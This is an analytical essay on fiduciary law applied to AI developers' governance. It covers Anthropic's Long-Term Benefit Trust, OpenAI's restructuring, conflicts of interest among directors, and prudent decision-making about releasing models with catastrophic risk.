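Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under section 3556. It could hardly be charitable, because a charity may not exist partly for private profit, and the Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, which includes stockholders' returns. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust therefore has no attorney general to enforce its purpose.

Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026, and much of what outsiders know comes from the lawyers who helped design it. They explained in a 2023 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, though they did not specify the size or the period. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose,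 but the company can refuse to protect customers' confidences or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before choosing a new trustee.

Stockholders are an odd choice to enforce a trust that exists partly to restrain the pursuit of profit. If the trustees filled their board seats with people who cared only about growth, few stockholders would have a reason to sue. A hospital harmed by an Anthropic model might have a stronger reason. Since the Trust's purpose includes the interests of people the company materially affects, the hospital could claim a more specific interest than the general public's and ask the court to appoint someone to enforce the trust. But the trust agreement may already rule out such requests.

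Delaware also lets the parties to a purpose trust change its terms by agreement if every serving enforcer consents or does not object, and the public has no say in the change. But Anthropic's purpose also depends on the company's own public benefit provisions. The Standard reported that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow those provisions if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Trust's share.

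A purpose trust need not be this private. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has a trust with a public agreement. The amended version that the Oversight Board (2023) published includes Meta's promise that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual pieces of content. Before Anthropic filed to go public, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had not shown that its trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The filing addressed part of this complaint by describing the Trust's votes.

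### The hospital that wanted to become something else

A charity's directors have no beneficiaries to consult, so its stated purpose is their main instruction. The leading American case on the duty of obedience to that purpose involved the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869. Its certificate of incorporation listed its purposes as running a hospital, teaching specialists and doing research.

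In January 1999 the hospital's finance chief forecast losses of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for the year, and a cancer centre offered to buy its building. The board voted to sell within five weeks. The final plan was to sell to the cancer centre and a property developer, close the hospital, end its teaching and spend the money on outpatient clinics in parts of New York with too few doctors.

New York law required a court to approve the hospital's sale, and the state's attorney general opposed it. The judge in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999) heard thirteen days of evidence. The board's financial adviser would earn 1% of the price if a sale went through, and had concluded that the hospital business was worth nothing. The board had agreed to accept about $45 million for property that an appraiser valued at $46 million to $55 million. Its minutes recorded no discussion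 of how to use the proceeds. A few months earlier, when doctors complained of mismanagement, the board's president had told one of them that he would sell the hospital if they gave him a hard time.

The court refused to permit the sale. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a case summary, the sale failed both parts of the legal test. The price was unfair because it left out the value of a working hospital with a famous name. The sale also did not promote the hospital's purposes, because the board had decided to sell first and thought of the clinics afterwards. A board could give up its historic mission for a new one only as a last resort.

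The clinics might well have helped more people per dollar than the hospital, but they would have been a different charity because they would have offered no inpatient surgery and trained no specialists. The old mission had not become hopeless, either. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that about half a dozen parties were interested in taking over or merging with the hospital, and that the board now had to choose the offer that best fitted its mission.

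### Whether obedience is a separate duty

Lawyers disagree about whether obedience is a separate duty. New York Law Journal's *The Duties of Governing Board Members* lists it beside care and loyalty. Legal scholar Rob Atkinson's *Obedience as the Foundation of Fiduciary Duty* (2008) treats it as the basis of the other two. By contrast, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), an article on OpenAI, cites only loyalty and care from the American Law Institute's restatement of charity law. It describes a board's duties as owed to the charity "in light of its charitable purposes", which accounts for the purpose without adding a third duty.

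One argument against a third duty, obedience, is that the word can suggest a board must never seek a new purpose, when sometimes it ought to. The argument for it is that a careful board with no conflicts can still abandon its mission. A court may defer to such a board if only loyalty and care apply, but a separate duty of obedience requires the court to compare the decision with the purpose for itself. *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties* (Becker's ASC) notes that the court criticised the Manhattan board for disobedience, not for self-dealing or missing the highest bid. But the board had also been careless, so it might have lost anyway. The label matters less in Delaware, because the special duty from *Oberly v. Kirby* already requires much the same thing.

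### OpenAI's restructuring and cy près

Under OpenAI's first plan, which resembled the hospital's, the nonprofit would give up control of the company and fund health care, education and science. As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI held that this changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. She thought that would be plausible for a charity with general aims, but that OpenAI's purpose was specifically tied to controlling how the company developed AI.

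The certificate she quotes supports her only in part. The purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research. It does not mention a subsidiary, and the nonprofit existed for more than three years before it had one. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz themselves accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it received fair payment for its assets, including its control, and most of its board members had no financial interest in OpenAI. Its new work would also have to include monitoring AI companies and reporting on them, so paying for hospitals and schools was harder to defend than giving up control.

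A charity that wants to move existing assets to a new purpose usually needs a court to apply cy près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". After slavery ended, for instance, a Massachusetts court in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) redirected a fund for campaigning against slavery to helping formerly enslaved people. Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that a court first asks whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the new purpose must be close to the old one.

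OpenAI's only real argument was impracticability, since investors were demanding a new structure. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion on terms that could have required it to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that the nonprofit exists to protect humanity and has no duty to win the race to AGI. OpenAI had also agreed to the deadline, so the deadline would have been a poor excuse in court.

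Delaware's rule for trusts is narrower. Under Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the court intervenes when a purpose becomes unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. This rule may not apply directly to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a corporation, but it applies to trusts like Anthropic's unless their terms provide otherwise.

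No court had to decide the cy près question, because OpenAI changed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state did not object to the revised version, under which the nonprofit kept control. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letters, reported that the company's certificate now adopts the charitable mission as its public benefit. So the charity, unlike the hospital, kept its core activity. Obedience now depends on how the Foundation uses its control and money. It first committed $25 billion to health and to helping society withstand the risks of AI. Helping society withstand those risks fits the purpose well, but health spending fits only if AI does much of the health work or the money helps spread AI's benefits.

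### The missing word "safely"

Ebrahim took the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's 2024 tax form as a sign that the board had abandoned its mission of safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The older forms that Aprill and colleagues quote make the change look smaller.

| Tax form for | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" |
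| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI "that benefits humanity" |
| 2022 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

"Safely" was therefore a recent addition. The nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate, and the version that Chan Loui quoted in 2025 used "safely" only in a supporting sentence about work the nonprofit "may" do. The 2024 tax form brought the mission statement into line with the certificate's main purpose, and OpenAI's *Our structure* uses the same wording. The form also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016, and this is better evidence of a change in priorities than the removal of "safely".

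Ebrahim also argued that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring the company's certificate to include the mission-first rule for safety and security. But a director who follows that rule still has only the words "benefits all of humanity" to guide her. She could not approve a model that she expected to kill millions of people, but she could argue that a risky model would save more people than it killed.

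The certificate changed more than the tax forms did. Under the original 2015 text, the nonprofit would seek to "open source technology for the public" when applicable, meaning that anyone could use and modify it. Under the later text, the nonprofit commits only to distributing technology for the public benefit. Chan Loui notes that a charity cannot simply change the purpose of assets already devoted to it, so the earliest donations may still be bound by the open-source commitment, though "when applicable" gives the nonprofit wide discretion.

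### Two readings of "all of humanity"

"Benefits all of humanity" could mean that every person gains, or that humanity gains in total even though some people lose.

Suppose OpenAI could release a cheap model that does most clerical work. Prices fall, and 7.96 billion people each gain $100 a year. The other 40 million are clerks, who each lose $5,000 a year even after the lower prices. The gains come to $796 billion a year and the losses to $200 billion. If the purpose is to increase the total benefit, OpenAI may release the model. If every person must gain, it may not, unless someone pays the clerks more than they lose. That would take just over $25 a year from each person who gained, but OpenAI cannot tax them. The Foundation could not pay for long either. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put its stake at about $130 billion in October 2025.

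The wording somewhat supports the stricter reading. "All of humanity" suggests that nobody should be left out, whereas "humanity as a whole", the phrase on the 2016 form, suggests a total. Judging by the total also permits very harsh results, since OpenAI could release the model in the example even if each clerk lost $19,000 a year.

But if every decision had to benefit every person, OpenAI could release almost nothing, because nearly any useful technology takes a job or a customer from somebody. Charity law does not require this either, since a hospital can be charitable without treating everyone. The stricter reading is more workable if it applies to all of a steward's decisions together, so that each person must end up better off than if nobody had built AGI. OpenAI could then release the clerical model if it had good reason to expect that the clerks would later gain more from, say, cheaper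 medicine than they had lost in wages, but it could not adopt a plan that left them worse off for the rest of their lives, however much everyone else gained.

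## Conflicts of interest when the steward also sells AI

Someone at the company has to decide whether a particular model "benefits all of humanity", however a court reads that phrase. That person may own shares that will rise in value if the model goes on sale sooner. Trust law would normally bar them from taking part in the decision. Judges developed the relevant rules in disputes over a market, a hotel and a textile company, and in two of the cases the people who sued had lost nothing.

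### Three cases

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not have enforced the terms against a minor, and the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits, though he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But trustees would have little reason to press for renewal if they could keep leases that landlords would not renew for the beneficiary.

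*Meinhard v Salmon* (1928) concerned two men who had shared the profits of a twenty-year lease on a Manhattan hotel, which Salmon managed. Shortly before the lease ended, the landlord offered Salmon a new one for a much larger redevelopment, and he accepted without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a 4–3 majority, held Salmon to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive" and gave Meinhard almost half of the new venture. Cardozo left open whether Salmon could have kept the new lease if he had told Meinhard about the offer and both had been free to compete for it.

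The result in *Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is harder to accept. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a poorly performing textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, thought they could raise the company's value by selling some of its assets. The trust could not buy a controlling stake without a court's permission, and its most active trustee did not want to buy one. So the two men risked their own money and bought 21,986 shares. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already held.

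Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued for his five-eighteenths share of their profit, roughly £20,800. The House of Lords ruled for him by three votes to two but let the men deduct a generous allowance for their work.

Nobody doubted their honesty. But they had learned about the company, and had the chance to buy shares, because they were acting for the trust, and they lacked the informed consent of everyone they acted for. The trustees might also have asked Boardman whether to seek permission to buy the shares themselves, and he could hardly have given impartial advice while he wanted the shares. Making the men give up the profit spares the court from guessing what the trustees would have done with a disinterested adviser, and it removes the same temptation for future solicitors.

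A director of an AI developer would be in Boardman's position if she bought shares in a chip maker after learning from confidential test results that the company was about to do very well. It would not matter that the developer had lost nothing.

### Three ways out, and two for humanity

Under the no-further-inquiry rule, the widow could undo the sale of the house, even at a fair price, just by showing that the trustee had a personal interest. The Uniform Trust Code is less strict when a trustee deals with a company in which the trustee has an interest. It presumes a conflict, but the trustee can try to show that the deal was fair.

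*Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) lists three exceptions to the strict rule against conflicts of interest: the terms of the trust can authorise the conflict, the beneficiaries can consent once they know the facts, or a court can approve the transaction in advance. Eight billion people cannot jointly consent, so an AI steward can rely only on the terms of the trust or a court's approval.

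A settlor who lets his sister, as trustee, buy the family house has usually considered whether to trust her, whereas a developer that writes its own terms is authorising its own conflicts. In *Trusting Trustees*, Leslie (2005) argues that courts should generally enforce narrow waivers but not routinely enforce broad ones, particularly if the trustee is an institution. She worries that if enough trustees exempt themselves, others will stop thinking of self-dealing as wrong. On her approach, a steward's terms might allow a director to hold a stated number of shares, but not give her general permission to make whatever deals she thinks reasonable.

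A court asked to approve a transaction considers whether the transaction is in the beneficiaries' best interest, and it can appoint someone to speak for those who are unborn or incapable. A charity's trustee can also seek the attorney general's approval. Langbein points out that a trustee who has this approval is safe in practice, since the attorney general is usually the only person who could sue. This makes the terms that attorneys general negotiate with an AI developer especially important.

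### Langbein against Leslie

Langbein wants to relax the strict rule because it can punish people for helping the trust. One of his examples is *In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case from 1946. The executors of an estate had an offer for a piece of land, but one of them, Ely, thought the Woolworth company would pay more. To persuade the others to wait, he promised to buy the land himself at the price already offered if nobody else did. Woolworth did not bid, the first buyer did not return, and Ely had to buy. Years later some of the beneficiaries persuaded a court to undo the sale, although the judge had no doubt that Ely had acted honestly and paid a fair price.

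Langbein argues that the rule made more sense around 1800. The English Court of Chancery then took evidence in writing and had no cross-examination, so its judges had little hope of finding out what a trustee had done. A modern court can make a trustee produce her records and answer questions under oath. Langbein would still presume that a conflicted transaction was wrong, but would let the trustee prove that she had acted prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

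Some American law has moved toward his view. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a website for lawyers' articles, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does not make an agent liable just because she also benefits, as long as she acts carefully and in her principal's best interest. Another JD Supra commentary objects to a similar "downgrade" in the Uniform Trust Code. The Code generally requires trustees to act "solely in the interests" of the beneficiaries, but when they vote shares or control a company, they must act in the beneficiaries' "best interests". The OpenAI Foundation does roughly this when it controls a company through shares, although it is a charitable corporation and the Code does not govern it.

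Melanie Leslie defends the strict rule as a substitute for protections that beneficiaries lack. Beneficiaries often know too little to monitor a trustee, cannot easily leave, and have no share price to watch for signs of trouble. Leslie (2010) argues in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves* that charities need the rule too, because nobody with money at stake can sue and attorneys general rarely do. Directors are reluctant to challenge a colleague, and most people overestimate their own fairness.

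Her best example is the financier Ezra Merkin, who sat on the investment committees of two institutions. Yeshiva University invested millions of dollars in a hedge fund he controlled, and New York's attorney general alleged that he quietly passed the money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The other, the charity UJA-Federation, did not let directors manage its money, would not hire a manager whose strategy it did not understand, and invested nothing with Merkin.

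Leslie would let a charity do business with a director if the board approved the deal in advance and showed that it was better than the market offered, perhaps by 20%. Langbein also favors advance approval. If a trustee could have sought it but did not, he would make her pay the legal costs of a beneficiary who challenged her. So they disagree mainly about how to treat a fiduciary who acts first and justifies herself afterwards.

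Langbein's case for letting a conflicted trustee show that her decision was in the beneficiary's best interest depends on courts being able to find out what happened. A director might vote to release a model because, she says, six more months of testing would teach the company nothing. Her emails may show whether she believed this, but a court would struggle to find out whether it was true, because the people who understand the tests best work for the company and a flaw may take years to cause harm.

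Langbein puts the burden of proof on the fiduciary, so a director ought to lose if no independent expert can confirm her account. In practice, a judge might accept the word of the company's own engineers, many of whom would own its shares. For safety decisions, then, the best-interest defence would either be almost as strict as the old rule or rely on people with the same conflict. The old rule depends on whether the director owns shares, which is easy to check.

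Langbein has the stronger argument about ordinary purchases. Chips and electricity have market prices, and a director who offers the company cheap power from a plant he partly owns may be helping it. Langbein also accepts that discouraging conflicts a fiduciary could have avoided is often sensible. The conflict created by a director's shares is usually avoidable, because the company could pay her in cash.

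### A vote on a safety delay

Suppose a director holds $100 million of her company's stock, and the board is about to vote on delaying a model for further safety tests. She expects the delay to reduce the stock's value by 5%, which would cost her $5 million.

| | May she vote? | If she votes for immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Strict trust rule | Only if the terms or a court authorised it beforehand | A court can set the decision aside, however sensible it was |
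| Best-interest defence | Yes, at her own risk | She must prove that release was prudent and best for the beneficiaries |
| PBC balancing | Usually yes | The decision stands if the board was informed and kept within the bounds of sound judgement |

A court can usefully set the decision aside only before the model is released. Unlike a house, which a court can return to a trust, a model can't be retrieved once customers have used it for a year or thieves have copied it. The court might order the director to hand over $5 million, but it would first have to accept that a loss she avoided counts as a profit. For a decision like this, the strict rule is useful mainly because it keeps her out of the vote.

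A director who owns $100 million of stock in a public benefit corporation (PBC) may vote because the statute treats stock ownership the same way as in an ordinary company. That rule makes sense in an ordinary company, because owning stock gives a director the same interest as the stockholders she serves. But a PBC director must also weigh other interests, and her stock gives her a reason to favour the stockholders.

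On safety issues, OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule and must consider only the mission. A director with stock may still vote, but she has to ignore its value. If a director with $5 million at stake votes to release a model immediately and explains that patients need it, nobody else can tell whether the money influenced her, and she may not know either.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began with something close to the no-profit rule. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, which Latsonas quotes, OpenAI declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that none of its income or assets would benefit any director. After the October 2025 restructuring, investors and staff owned about three-quarters of the business.

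The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to put the mission first when deciding safety and security matters, without considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on those matters, and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

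Other terms leave more to the company. Most of its directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. OpenAI also promised conflict-of-interest policies, annual public reports on its mission, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. Under the agreement, which neither side can end alone, the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest therefore still has some standing, even though OpenAI's newer principles omit the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty.

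On 9 September 2026, with less than two months of the agreement's first year left, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second separate director. The other nine of its eleven directors still sat on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of that year. The group accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but the memorandum's wording leaves some doubt. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

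A director who sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's has conflicting duties even if she owns no stock. She may help the company decide how much testing a model needs, then have to judge for the Foundation whether that testing was enough. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that two of the directors on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

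Some evidence suggests that the separate committee matters. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that the company had not resisted. He also said the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own for this work.

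### Outside holdings

The same lawsuit revealed conflicts over OpenAI's suppliers and partners. According to the report card, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

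The group says, citing a court filing, that Altman holds stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also cites a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee, which is investigating, and a letter from ten state attorneys general asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings. The filing is good evidence of what Altman owns. The letters show that officials are concerned, but they are not findings against him.

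The report card calls all this "a pattern of self-dealing", but it does not establish who approved the Cerebras contract or whether OpenAI paid too much. Those facts would probably decide the matter under Delaware company law, which accepts a deal if disinterested directors approve it or if it is fair. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee with a significant stake in Cerebras would have to show that the terms were fair. Leslie's even stricter test would have required OpenAI to show, before signing, that the same computing would cost about $25 billion elsewhere. The memorandum does not excuse the contract, because the attorney general accepted directors who sit on both boards but did not approve any particular purchase.

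OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card directly. KPBS (2025) reported that the company did not respond when CalMatters, a news organisation, asked in October 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence. OpenAI's position therefore has to be drawn from its commitments in the memorandum and from Kolter's testimony. OpenAI could also fairly argue that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate director depends on what the company shows him. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings reduces that problem, but the memorandum does not give other separate directors the same right.

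### Anthropic's trustees and the people they appoint

Anthropic's trustees come closer to the strict rule because they still have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) confirmed this when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined them in January. A trustee considering whether to replace a director therefore has no shares of her own in the company to worry about.

But the rule evidently does not stop a trustee from joining the company later, because Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his decisions as a trustee. Even so, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a personal interest in staying on good terms with the people she supervises, and the strict rule would treat that interest as a conflict.

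Directors, not the trustees, vote on releases, and most directors have a financial interest. Financial Express lists their holdings from Anthropic's prospectus. A 5% fall in the share price from the offer price would cost Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, about $1 billion each. If they give away 80% of their equity, as Anthropic's leaders have pledged, each would still lose about $200 million. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, would lose about $730,000. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix whom the Trust appointed, would lose about $39,000 on his own shares. Yasmin Razavi owns no shares herself, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own shares.

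The Trust's independence therefore doesn't remove the conflict among the directors, though the size of the conflict varies enormously from one director to another. Hastings is so wealthy that his loss would probably matter little to him. The founders would find their losses much harder to ignore, and they control the election of three of the seven directors.

### Comparing the remedies

Recusal, in which a director with a conflict leaves the room and does not vote, works well when few directors are affected. If Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo stay out of decisions about Cerebras, others can negotiate with the company, although executives who report to Altman may still know what he wants. Recusal is much less practical for safety decisions at Anthropic. If everyone who owned shares, or worked for an investor that did, had to recuse themselves, at most one of the seven directors would remain.

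With separate boards, someone without a stake can make the decision. This is expensive because the separate directors need their own staff, lawyers and access to test results. Without these, they would have to trust the company's account, and their independence would achieve little.

Capped returns reduce the conflict without removing anyone. Suppose the director's stock is worth $100 million because it has a 10% chance of paying $1 billion and is otherwise worthless, and the delay would reduce the chance of success to 9.5%. If a cap limited her payout to $100 million, her stake would be worth $10 million and the delay would cost her $500,000 instead of $5 million. But a cap makes little difference unless it is well below what she might otherwise receive. OpenAI abandoned its caps in the 2025 restructuring, partly because investors wanted ordinary shares.

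Surrender of profits, the remedy in *Boardman*, applies only if someone discovers the breach and sues. If the director had a 10% chance of repaying the $5 million, voting for immediate release would still leave her $4.5 million better off on average. The remedy suits side deals such as buying a supplier's shares, which leave records and produce a profit that a court can measure.

Separation is the most promising of the four for safety decisions because it doesn't require anyone to judge a director's motives or detect her misconduct afterwards. OpenAI has only part of such a system, since the memorandum bars only the safety committee's chair from the company's board. Barring all the committee's members from that board and from owning stock in OpenAI or its suppliers would make the committee more independent. Anthropic could give its trustees a similar power to delay a release, provided they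 could not take a job at the company for some years after serving.

People with no stake may delay too readily because they lose nothing by it, as critics of the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 would expect. The company could therefore require them to give written reasons for each delay and to review the delay every month.

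## What prudence requires when an error cannot be undone

A director with no stake in the company can still release a model carelessly. The duty of care, or prudence, developed around investments, where a trustee who loses money on one share may make it back on others. The worst accidents that AI developers warn about would kill everyone, so no later success could make up for them.

### The prudent trustee

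A wealthy Bostonian left $50,000 in trust to support his widow. After her death, the capital was to go to Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital. His will let the trustees buy "safe and productive stock", and they bought shares, including some in manufacturing companies. The shares fell, and the college and the hospital asked the trustees to make up the loss.

In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Putnam ruled for the trustees. The college and the hospital had argued that manufacturing shares put the capital at risk. He replied that banks also fail, land titles can be defective, and governments run short of credit: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." A trustee had only to act faithfully and with sound discretion, as prudent people do with money they mean to keep rather than gamble.

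Putnam also said a trustee could not buy lottery tickets, even if the dead man had been lucky with them. She also could not put the fund into a company that paid large dividends but whose charter would expire around the time the widow was likely to die, because the college and the hospital would then get nothing. Putnam would excuse a fall in value, but not a plan that used up the whole fund before the later beneficiaries received anything.

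The modern version is the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which nearly all states have enacted. Under the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2009), a court must assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio. The trustee must diversify unless special circumstances make that unwise, and must make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. If she has special skills, or became trustee by claiming to have them, she must use them. The rule is still "a test of conduct and not of resulting performance", in the words of a Florida statute published by the Florida House of Representatives.

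The Act governs the investment of trust property, but its rule on special skills would also suit AI developers well. Under that rule, a company that asks for the public's confidence because it understands AI safety better than its rivals could not excuse missing a danger by saying that an ordinary software company would have missed it too.

### What directors have to watch

The business judgment rule gives directors more freedom than trustees. Allen (1996) explained the rule in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had to pay about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Allen wrote that directors are not liable even for a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious", as long as they used a rational process or tried in good faith to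 advance the company's interests.

Part of his reason was that investors who hold shares in many companies can accept more risk in each. Directors who had to pay for every decision that looked unwise would avoid risky projects that those investors would want. A pension fund with shares in 500 companies can afford to lose one, but this reasoning does not extend to humanity, which has no other holdings to fall back on.

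Allen also held that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings them the information they need. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to oversee the company makes them liable, and he thought the Caremark directors had very probably done enough.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to the board of Blue Bell, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The court reasoned that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream (Strine, 2019). Yet according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving safety reports, and warnings that reached managers never reached the directors. The court let the case proceed.

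Blue Bell's directors pointed out that managers discussed operations with them, but the court said that managers raise some operational issue at every company's board meetings, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019). Nominal compliance with federal food rules did not show that the board was monitoring safety either. Jones Day (2019) said the decision did not greatly change the law, because it only required directors to try to set up a reasonable system. In a later case about a restaurant chain, a judge said that ignoring a single warning might be enough for a claim if the warning was striking, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers* (2023).

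Safety is at least as central to a frontier AI developer as it was to Blue Bell. But Allen was writing about losses from breaking the law, and a dangerous model may be legal. The duty also protects the company rather than the people it harms. The Blue Bell lawsuit was about the stockholders' losses, which Strine called less consequential than the three deaths.

### A loss that ends the trust

Sarenski's *Uncompensated risk* quotes the Act's official commentary on why a trustee may buy risky shares. Shares in a start-up are riskier than shares in an established company, so investors demand a higher expected return. A trustee can accept that risk if the rest of the portfolio can absorb the loss.

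Suppose a trustee divides $1 million equally among 100 start-ups. Each has a 1% chance of failing in any year and otherwise grows by 10%, and one failure does not make another more likely. In a typical year one start-up fails, the other 99 grow, and the fund gains 8.9%. If she divides the money equally again each year, she will probably have around $71 million after fifty years.

Now suppose she puts the whole fund into one bet a year on the same terms. The expected return is still 8.9% a year, because 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, and the average result after fifty years is still about $71 million. But the chance that the fund survives all fifty bets is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%. If it survives, it is worth about $117 million, and otherwise it is worth nothing. From the 69th bet onwards, the fund has more likely than not been lost.

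If she considered only the expected return on the next bet, she would never find a reason to stop. Diversification protected the first fund because 99 other companies could make up for one failure. A single failure in the second fund takes everything, so diversification cannot protect it.

Extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, could not be undone. If five developers each released two models a year, and each model carried a 1% chance of such a disaster, they would release fifty of these models in five years. Each board would see only its own ten releases, which together would have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. A prudent steward therefore has to consider the risk other developers are adding as well as its own.

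Courts usually review a trustee's conduct after a loss, but an irreversible error with advanced AI might leave no court and no beneficiary. Someone therefore has to check the steward's reasoning before the steward acts.

### Told that the risk is between 1% and 10%

Suppose experts tell a board that a planned model has a 1% to 10% chance of killing all eight billion people. The model would also speed up medical research enough to save 100 million lives on average.

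If the board goes by expected value, it weights each possible result by its probability. At a 1% risk, releasing the model would cause 80 million expected deaths and save 100 million lives, so the board should release it. At 10%, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, so it should not. The break-even point is 1.25%, and it would be lower if the board also counted the future people who would never be born. The experts' range includes risks on both sides of that point, so the range alone doesn't determine the decision. If the board treats the two ends of the range as equally likely, it should use 5.5% and refuse. Expected value has the advantage of counting the patients who would die during a delay, but a trustee who followed it would keep making her annual bet until she lost everything.

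Another standard is a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the board would refuse even if the most optimistic expert was right, so it would not have to decide which expert to believe. But any ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and a ceiling for each model lets the total risk build up. To keep the total risk from fifty releases below 1%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 1 in 5,000.

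In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) defends two kinds of precaution. One is to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The strictest version, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. It is most plausible when nobody can assign probabilities, and a tenfold disagreement about an event that has never happened comes close to that. Under maximin, the board would refuse, but it would also have to refuse if the risk were one in a billion. Maximin also gives no answer if the worst result of waiting is that another company's model kills everyone.

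Sunstein's other principle covers harm that is irreversible and poorly understood. Regulators should then accept some loss to keep an "option" to prevent the harm later. Suppose six months of tests would show whether the risk is 1% or 10%, each equally likely, and the delay would mean 2 million fewer lives saved if the board then released the model. Releasing it now would kill 340 million more people than it saved, on average. Never releasing it would save nobody. If the board waits and the tests show a 1% risk, releasing the model would save a net 18 million lives. If they show a 10% risk, the board refuses to release it. Waiting therefore saves 9 million lives on average, so it is the best choice even by expected value.

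That result holds only if the board learns the answer from the tests. If it waits six months, learns nothing and then releases the model anyway, people will have died whom an earlier release could have saved. A board that delays should therefore write down what it hopes to find out.

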